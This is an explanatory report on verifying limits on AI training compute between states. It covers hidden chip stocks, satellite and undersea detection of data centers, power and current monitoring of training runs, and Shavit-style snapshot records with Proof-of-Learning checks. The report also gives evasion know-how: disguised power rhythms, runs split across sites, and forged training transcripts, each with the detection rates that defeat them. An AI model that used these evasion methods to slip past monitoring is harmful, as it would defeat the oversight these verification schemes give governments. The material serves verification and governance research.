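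Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 estimate starts from a world total of 20.2 million existing chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

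The underlying figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch estimates how many chips of each type have been sold, mainly from the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors report. It then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. To measure the uncertainty, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to 20.2 million "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The missing million is therefore an amount of computing power, and the number of physical chips could be quite different.

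I would not lean on that million as a firm limit.

The main problem is that knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked just for large and visible sites. A company with well-documented purchases could still keep some of its chips in an undeclared building, and a government could pool chips from several companies. Epoch's April overview doesn't divide the Chinese holdings among owners, so sales figures can't rule out that many of those chips are in one place.

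Errors in the accounts can also be as large as the amount in question. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its total, which was about a million H100-equivalents too high because it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other". The total also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, about a tenth of the 20.2 million.

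Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape existing controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch used two methods. It added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the amount each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

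The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch allows for about 10% to 80%. Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Most of these smugglers were traders evading a foreign government's rules. A state hiding chips from a treaty partner would have more resources, but it would face a verifier with inspection rights that US export officials lack.

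A hidden cluster of a million H100-equivalents would be two-thirds the size of the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, it would need about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An operator with that many undeclared chips would probably have to spread them over many buildings.

### What satellites can find

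The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards on the site. By October 14, a free image with ten-meter pixels showed the outline of the perimeter and disturbed ground. The developer, Khazna, announced the project the next day. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

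Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the same study. Khazna first promised to open in the third quarter of 2025, then gave a date of December 2026 for the initial phase, 26 months after the groundwork became visible. A verifier watching the site would have had about two years to ask questions before the first phase was complete, compared with 29 days to detect a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips.

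But the study started from a known location. In May 2024 the site was cleared ground that could have become almost anything, and the equipment that best identifies a data center, such as its cooling system and substations, usually arrives after the roof and walls. Satellite images can't show the chips inside a building, and the Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. An operator that moves into an existing building also avoids much of the visible construction.

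The size of a finished data center largely determines whether anyone can recognize it from above. All the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building, and larger facilities need more distinctive equipment to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Computing power | Electricity | Typical cooling equipment | How distinctive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
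| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | Similar units serve 43% of US commercial buildings |

They also cite Joshua Clymer's test of a classifier that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to establish an exact cutoff, but cooling equipment may explain why it would be around this size. Smaller data centers are also harder to identify from electricity records. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and factories and cryptocurrency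 miners can have equally steady loads. As chips become more efficient, data centers will also be able to provide more computing power without drawing more electricity.

These figures are for data centers that nobody is trying to hide. If an operator disguises the building, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a search for secret data centers may work if the agreement covers only sites of more than 50,000 chips. A site of 50,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. Some proposals set much lower thresholds. One that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, which no satellite could distinguish from ordinary office equipment. Below 10,000 H100-equivalents, a verifier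 would have to rely mainly on chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

### Data centers under the sea

An operator could also try to hide its chips from satellites by putting them under water. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which would mean 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each. Existing undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater would cool the chips.

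Repairs would be much harder. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but nobody could repair a failed server until the capsule came up. A large training run needs frequent work on its network connections, as Meta's interruptions show. The operator would have to install many spare chips and links or repeatedly send ships to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than about cost and speed could manage it.

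Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse their heat until the change in surface temperature was indistinguishable from natural variation. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers of the capsules, often inside the other state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make similar electrical hums. Construction would be easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes much the same skill as making the capsules. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables the cluster would need. A verifier could track these ships and watch the shipyards. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians could reach the chips and deliveries would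 attract less attention.

### The same number of chips, more computing power

An inspector who has found every chip still won't know what the operator computed with them last month. A correct count also goes out of date as operators replace old chips with faster ones. Teague and colleagues put the interval between GPU generations at 12 to 18 months, and say sealed underwater capsules are designed for deployments of three to five years. An operator that kept its chips for four years could therefore skip two or three generations before replacing them. The old chips might still work, which is another reason for inspectors to witness their destruction.

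Performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, according to an Epoch AI figure quoted in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from the investment firm BOND. At that rate, a chip bought today does about 6.6 times as much as one bought four years ago. Epoch AI also estimates that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%.

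The computing power of the average chip can change considerably within a few months. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip in the later quarter had the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. Suppose an agreement allowed an operator 8,000 chips, on the assumption that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it a year. If the operator replaced 8,000 H100s with chips like these, it would have the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and could finish the run in less than five months, but inspectors would still count 8,000 chips.

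A cap in H100-equivalents would prevent this, but the parties would have to agree on how to convert each new chip. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit performance, and uses 16-bit performance for those that don't support 8-bit arithmetic. That conversion can be misleading for inference. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks using tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The same number of H100-equivalents could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. An agreement meant to limit how many AI agents a country can run would have to adjust its cap for that, even if every operator had stayed within it.

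## Continuous monitoring of training runs while they happen

A verifier can't tell from a count of chips whether they are training a model or answering users' questions, but can tell by observing them while they work. Occasional visits miss short runs, so catching a run in progress requires instruments that stay in place and record continuously.

### Signs of training

The chips in a training run exchange results at the end of every step, and none can begin the next step until the slowest has finished. In a large run this cycle takes about a second. The chips draw roughly 30% less power while they exchange results than while they calculate, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle throughout the run.

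Inference has no such shared rhythm. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds and removes requests at every step, so a server's power draw fluctuates without settling on one frequency. The fluctuations also partly cancel out across a building. When servers fluctuate independently, their combined swing grows with the square root of the number of servers. The combined swing of 10,000 such servers is therefore only about 100 times that of one server, compared with 10,000 times if they work in step.

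Training and inference also differ in their network traffic. Seferis and Fist (2026) note in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that chips training copies of the same model normally exchange about as much data as the model's size after each batch, or around two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Users mostly send and receive text. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates from Google's 2025 volumes that the text going into a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents averages 20 kilobytes a second. The fast cables between racks can carry about 400 gigabytes a second, 20 million times as much, although a model too large for one rack also needs those cables for inference.

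### Where the instruments would sit

AI chips already report their power use, temperature and activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites a classifier that uses these readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy. But the readings pass through the operator's software, which could replace them with false or old ones. The verifier can avoid this risk by using its own instruments.

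| Instrument | Where it sits | What it records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe | Around the power cable of one chip | Changes in current, thousands of times a second | Each chip needs its own |
| Power meter | On the supply to a rack or building | The combined rise and fall in power | Mixes all the jobs behind it |
| Network tap | On cables between servers, or on the building's outside connection | The amount, timing or content of traffic | May expose the operator's secrets |
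| Cameras and monitored doors | In the halls and at the perimeter | Chips that enter or leave | No information about what the chips compute |

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step, when the chip mostly moves data through its memory and its current becomes quieter.

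They also disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier trained without examples of it. The classifier detected training at least 99% of the time under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% of the time under the hardest. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

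A site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 of these probes, each protected against tampering, and inspectors would need access to every server. A meter on the building's supply is much easier to install.

Network taps fall between these extremes. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the connections between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory. Taps on the network cards and switches that link servers are more practical but reveal less. Both governments would have to confirm that a tap works as intended and has no hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway for all traffic into and out of a data center, but its timestamped fingerprints are for later checks rather than live alarms.

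Undeclared sites have no meters. At declared sites, meters and taps cover only the chips behind them, so the verifier also needs the cameras and perimeter controls that keep a chip count valid. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras data centers already have would probably be good enough for the perimeter if the two sides monitored them jointly.

### Finding the rhythm in a building's power supply

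In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined how much a verifier could learn from a single meter on a building's power supply. They simulated data centers in which either one large training run or inference made up 90% of the AI load. Eight smaller jobs ran in the background, some training models from scratch and others fine-tuning existing models (training them a little further). The verifier had to tell from five minutes of readings whether the large run was present.

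A real run's rhythm drifts, because one overheating chip or congested cable slows every step. In the simulations, a test that looked for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a tone as it drifts. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency stands out from the others in each frame. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to make this score as high as possible:

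score = average over the frames of (how far the chosen frequency stands out − a penalty for each step away from the previous frame's frequency)

A training run produces one strong frequency that moves slowly, so the method can follow it with few penalties. Under inference, the strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame, and the penalties for following it outweigh the gain. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of windows without the large run would exceed it. At that threshold, they detected every unhidden run when the drift was 0.4 cycles per second or less, and 96% at the largest drift they tried.

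The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because each reading then blended a high phase with a low one. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second, or two for every cycle of the fastest rhythm in the search.

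Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding a run, at 46 settings in all. The method still detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. The hardest runs to detect, from a variant they tested separately, escaped detection in 73% of windows. Hiding a run this well made the model learn less from the same amount of computing, though it didn't slow the chips. In a test on a model with only 30 million weights, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality, or 81% more after retuning. If the 93% figure held for a large run, a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips would take about 56 days instead of 29, giving the verifier nearly twice as long to notice it. However, nobody knows how much extra computing hiding would take at the scale of a frontier model.

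### A test that can be read at any time

A verifier can't raise an alarm every time a window crosses the 1% threshold. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows instead. They give each one a p-value, which is roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that scored at least as high. They convert the p-value into a score,

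1/(2√p)

and multiply the scores together as the windows come in. The alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000.

A window with p = 0.01 has a score of 5. Four in a row bring the product to 625 and a fifth brings it to 3,125, so the alarm sounds after 25 minutes. A window with p = 0.25 has a score of 1 and leaves the product unchanged. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 has a score of 0.71, which lowers the product.

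At a site with no large run, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score is exactly 1. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes all of it on each of a series of fair bets. The chance that it ever reaches $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the betting continues. So the verifier can check the product after every window and stop at any time, and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 0.1%. An ordinary test loses that protection if someone keeps checking the result until it looks suspicious. A simulation of 2,000 days without a large run produced three false alarms.

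This test caught 44% of the hardest hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the product did not tend to grow, so the verifier would gain little by watching for another week.

In these simulations the test and the run began together, but a real verifier wouldn't know when to start. Most windows at an honest site score below 1, and over a typical day they would shrink the product to around 10⁻²⁴. A run that began after such a day would need 39 windows at p = 0.01 to set off the alarm, which would take more than three hours. The verifier could reset the product to 1 every day, but each reset brings another 0.1% risk of a false alarm. That comes to about one false alarm every three years at a single site, or one a day across 1,000 sites.

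### Lawful work with the same rhythm

The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that high scores at an honest site occur only by chance. A site whose lawful work repeats in a regular cycle would score high in window after window. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a non-AI program with a cycle similar to training, inference requests that arrive in regular bursts, and a chip's power controller oscillating by itself. Each of the three more elaborate classifiers they tried labeled at least 97% of these recordings as training.

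Commercial inference might look similar to training when an operator has servers that only read long prompts, or processes a large batch of documents overnight. An agreement might also permit fine-tuning, or training below a compute threshold, and both have the same rhythm as forbidden training. Gravitational-wave researchers keep a catalogue of the tones their equipment produces, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep one for each data center. The operator could add to it by declaring regular jobs in advance.

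All of this evidence is synthetic. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real power records, which companies treat as confidential. The false-alarm rate is the least certain of their results because it depends entirely on what lawful work looks like. Tests on one chip can't replace measurements at a real facility, because a single chip never waits for others. On the older Nvidia chip they measured, an A100, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%.

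Data centers may also install batteries to protect the grid from these swings, and a large enough battery would smooth them out at the building's meter. The verifier would then need a meter between the battery and the chips, or one on the battery itself, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

A monitor can also check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, without trying to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November on one H200. He recorded the chip's current while it served a small model or sat idle, then flagged anything that differed from these recordings. On the test day the chip also ran 188 complete episodes of hidden training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor caught all of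 them, a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The low false-alarm rate was measured mostly on an idle chip, which ran inference for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. That is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour during inference. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, because a large run would set off thousands of probes together, but a routine software update might also change the current of every chip in a building at once.

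Lawful work also varies from day to day. When Kimpson used recordings from only a few minutes of one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same lawful work on other days. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That fault is obvious, but other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on lawful work. Inspectors might have taken the lack of alarms as a sign of compliance. They would need to witness the recordings being made, repeat them over several days, and regularly run known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works.

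### How much computing an energy total can hide

If an agreement limits the total number of FLOP, the verifier also needs to know how much the chips computed. It could compare the operator's declared work with the electricity the chips used, since every operation takes energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation this comparison could miss. It expresses the answer as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading can't rule out, divided by the most computation the machine could have done in the same period in the number format the operator declared. If β is 0.1, the operator might have hidden up to a tenth of that maximum.

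The comparison is weak because the energy per operation varies. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, mostly depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The verifier has to accept a reading at the top of this range as honest. If the declared work actually took the minimum, the difference could have paid for something else. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work used. The energy reading then limits hidden computation to

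h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26

The 0.51 is the least energy they measured for an extra operation, in picojoules, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's power use for anything other than calculation. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The lowest-energy operations use 8-bit numbers and run twice as fast, so this second limit is 2 × (1 − h). The lower of the two limits applies, and the verifier's worst case is h = 0.42, where both are about 1.16.

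So β is 1.16 in the worst case, which means the energy reading can't rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire capacity in the declared format. An operator might not be able to hide that much in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of that capacity in tests on real chips. They got β down to 0.059 only by adding several checks and assumptions. The verifier would have to rerun the declared work on its own chips and know the clock speed at which the operator ran it, but no instrument that can provide that speed is ready for use. The verifier would also have to assume that the hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as the two pieces of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip was never cold and idle.

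These figures are for individual A100s, and the calculation doesn't yet extend to a whole data center. If they held for 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 10 days at a β of 1.16 but would need 196 days at 0.059. A verifier could use the energy total to cross-check a declaration, but could hardly enforce a compute threshold with it.

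### Gaps in the record

A meter that is out of order for 1% of the year leaves 88 hours unobserved. In that time, a site with 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A site with a million chips could pass the threshold.

A second meter with its own power supply and storage would make gaps in the record rarer. The agreement could also count every unobserved hour as an hour of training at full speed, which would give the operator a reason to keep the instruments working. An honest operator would object to being penalized for a broken meter, but the agreement could excuse a gap if inspectors established that the building had no electricity at the time, because the chips couldn't have been computing.

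### Runs divided over time or between sites

A training run split across several sites can stay below the threshold at each one, even if every site's monitor works perfectly. Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers, which rent out chips, detect such runs by adding up their parts. Each provider would record a job's total operations, its speed and the traffic between its servers, and treat the job as possible training if any of the three exceeds a preset level. If the limit for a whole run is 10²⁶ operations, they suggest recording jobs from 10²⁴ upward. The provider would add together a customer's successive jobs, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, and refer the customer for inspection if the sum exceeds the limit.

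They accept that this will flag some innocent customers, and they aim to delay violators rather than make violations impossible. They think a developer that needs three years or more to finish a model would be too far behind the frontier to matter. The proposal depends on providers identifying their customers and reporting honestly. That may be reasonable for domestic regulation, but under a treaty the provider could be the operator that the verifier distrusts, so the verifier would need its own instruments to check the provider's figures.

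Seferis and Fist note that their method fails when the parallel parts of a training run exchange almost no data. They considered this unlikely in frontier training. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut communication about 500-fold, but only with models of at most a billion weights on four servers of eight chips each. That evidence is now old, and others take the possibility more seriously.

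MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concerns a proposed treaty under which operators must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A violator could try to train a model on many smaller, unregistered clusters connected over the internet. MIRI simulated such networks, extrapolating from published experiments, and added a memory limit to the treaty's definition of a cluster. It calculates that the limit would nearly double the violator's cost and require five times as many sites. These sites would have no meters, so MIRI relies on chip tracking, inspections of suspicious places and protection for whistleblowers. Technicians would have to visit each of the network's tens of thousands of sites.

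### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens both signs of training because the chips spend much of their time on inference and exchange far less data than in earlier training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that limits on traffic between servers might therefore barely slow reinforcement learning. The essay is based on about a week's research, not an experiment, but its point about how the chips spend their time doesn't depend on its more speculative estimates.

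It also says that developers typically update the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning. That is much longer than the cycles Kimpson and colleagues' meter method searches for, which last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. They limit their claims to training in that range and did not test the method on reinforcement learning. A verifier may have to establish that declared inference accounts for nearly all of the chips' computation (the essay suggests more than 95%), which is much harder than detecting a repeating cycle.

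### What should follow an alarm

An alarm from any of these instruments is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. The verifier should first check that the instrument is working and compare the signal with the site's catalogue of known rhythms. If neither check explains the signal, the operator should have a few hours to say which job was running and on which chips. Inspectors could then put current probes on a sample of those chips, or have the operator repeat the job while they watch the meter. If the operator can't reproduce the signal with lawful work, the inspectors would need to see the records of the original job.

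A week-long investigation leaves time to stop a 29-day run but not a three-day one, however quickly the alarm sounds. The agreement could therefore require operators of large sites to pause a suspect job and save its state as soon as the alarm sounds, so that an innocent operator loses only time. At one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites, pauses of a few hours would probably be tolerable. If false alarms were much more frequent, operators would press to have the automatic pause removed.

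## Records that let inspectors check a training run after it has ended

A live monitor has to detect a training run before it finishes. An agreement could instead require every run to leave a lasting record, so that an inspector who arrives weeks later can still find out what the chips did. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes infer past production from physical samples, but a chip used to train a model looks the same afterward as one used to answer users' questions, so the record has to be created while the chip is working.

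Records give inspectors more time to detect a training run. Without them, inspectors can find evidence of a 3-day run only while it is happening. If the operator has to keep records for a year afterward, inspectors have 368 days to find evidence, which makes occasional inspections useful again.

### Shavit's design

In the first step of Shavit's 2023 design, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. A large model is spread over many chips, so each weight snapshot contains only part of it. The firmware would also compute a hash of the snapshot, a short number that acts as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash, but nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write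 to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before a snapshot.

The operator would keep a transcript of every training run. The transcript would contain the settings and random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier would at first receive only hashes of these records. Even small runs would need transcripts, because the verifier can't tell from a fragment of a model how large a run produced it.

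In each monitoring period, inspectors would draw a random sample of chips from the register. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering with the logging. If the operator didn't want inspectors in its data centers, it could remove the storage from the servers and ship the servers to a neutral site.

For each hash, the operator would have to supply a training transcript for the hashed weights. The two sides would then test whether the training it describes would have produced those weights. If so, the verifier could use the transcript to work out how much computation the run took, what data it used and whether it broke the rules. Refusing to supply a transcript would count against the operator, just as refusing access does.

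### How many chips to check

Shavit's equation for the number of chips to check can be written in two parts:

s = (T_m / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to check in each monitoring period | 63 |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100) |
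| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| T_m | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The run in the example needs 114,600 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year, so a chip drawn at random from the owner's 100,000 has a 0.314% chance of having taken part. If chips log one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the participating chips log at least one in a 30-day period. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.298% for q, the chance that a single check finds evidence. By the same arithmetic as for spot checks on a chip stock, the chance that every check misses falls below 10% after 771 checks, or about 63 every 30 days for a year.

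The caption of Shavit's table gives T as 30 days, but the table's figures follow from a one-year run and a 30-day monitoring period. The difference hardly matters here, since a 30-day run would require 758 checks a year.

Under the same assumptions, with a world stock of about 20 million H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 3,170 chips for a year, and catching it would take about 15,300 checks a year. The number of checks is proportional to the stock's total computing power, a × C, so it would be the same for 10 million chips that are each twice as fast.

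Shavit compares the workload with that of the IAEA, which had 280 active inspectors in 2021. He assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would then require 232,000 checks a year, which about 232 inspectors could do if each checked 1,000 chips a year. At the same rate, 15 inspectors could carry out the 15,300 checks for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, though other staff would have to test the transcripts. But to catch a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would have to check 2.4 million of 10 million H100s every year.

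These figures overstate the number of checks needed in one way and understate it in another. The equation treats every chip as running at full speed. At a more realistic 40%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use two and a half times as many chips, and about 6,100 checks would be enough. But a snapshot from early in a run can't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before reaching the limit. The equation therefore gives 90% detection only for runs of at least twice H. To have a 90% chance of catching any run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the agreement would have to set its limit at 5 × 10²⁵, which would double the number of checks.

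### Short runs become easier to catch

An operator can avoid occasional visits by using more chips and finishing sooner, but this doesn't help it avoid snapshots. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.16 million chip-days at full speed, whether the operator uses many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer. It therefore leaves about 116,000 snapshots either way, and using more chips leaves evidence on more of them.

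| Length of the run | Chips used | Chips with a snapshot | Chance that one month's checks (about 1,256) find evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 386,000 | 100,000 | 99.8% |
| 30 days | 38,600 | 36,700 | 90% |
| 1 year | 3,170 | 3,170 | 18%, but about 90% over 12 months |

Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips for less time always raises the chance of detection. He also finds that using fewer chips for longer barely helps the operator. Making the run even 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors draw more samples while it lasts. Without records, a 3-day run would have required 280 visits a year.

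### Testing a transcript without repeating the run

How much inspectors can learn from a snapshot depends on the transcript that explains it, so they need to test the transcript. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the run itself. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) describes a method that takes less, originally meant to let a developer prove it had trained a model rather than stolen it. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training between the two with the recorded data, and measures how far the result is from the later checkpoint. The transcript passes if every difference is below a small tolerance.

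The operator has to commit to the transcript before it learns which segments the verifier will repeat. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calculates the odds for a run of 200 steps of which the verifier repeats ten. The verifier's chance of picking at least one false step is 5% if the run contains one, 23% if it contains five and 41% if it contains ten.

Those odds are worrying because a forger may not need many false steps. An operator could accurately describe the last tenth of a forbidden run but claim that it was the whole run, so that only the starting point would be false. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, which the verifier can check directly. An operator that declares it started from an existing model would also need that model's training transcript.

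Developers also won't hand their data and weights to a rival government. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The operator would load the real files onto the cluster, which would confirm that they match the hashes, repeat the chosen segments and report only whether the transcript passed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply its own equipment and that the two sides cross-check the results under controls that protect the operator's secrets. This avoids the need for a computer that both governments trust.

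### Why an honest run may not repeat exactly

Chips round numbers after almost every operation, so the order of addition affects the result. If a chip kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and so would adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 would give 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can give different results when it schedules the work differently. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove cheating, so *Proof-of-Learning* needs a tolerance, which a forger can try to stay within.

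The alternative is to fix the order of every operation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way in *OPEN-1B*, so anyone can repeat any step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. The auditor can even do this on a single machine by running the cluster's calculations one after another.

With this exactness, the software ran about five times slower than an optimized version without it on the same 48 H100s, and hashing the model's state after every step cut the speed by another 22%. Shavit expected operators to accept an overhead of 1% of training costs much more readily than one of 20%. *OVIG* (2026) also describes exact repetition as hard to deploy in optimized training, and proposes checking gradients (the calculated changes to the weights) within a measured tolerance instead. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a computation was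 correct without revealing its inputs, but *OVIG* finds that they still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

### Forged transcripts

*Proof-of-Learning* argued from experiments that forging a transcript would take as much computation as honest training. Other researchers soon found a counterexample. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then described forgeries that work under different test settings and need a fraction of the computation of earlier ones. It concluded that nobody can design a provably robust test of this kind without better understanding how deep learning finds its solutions.

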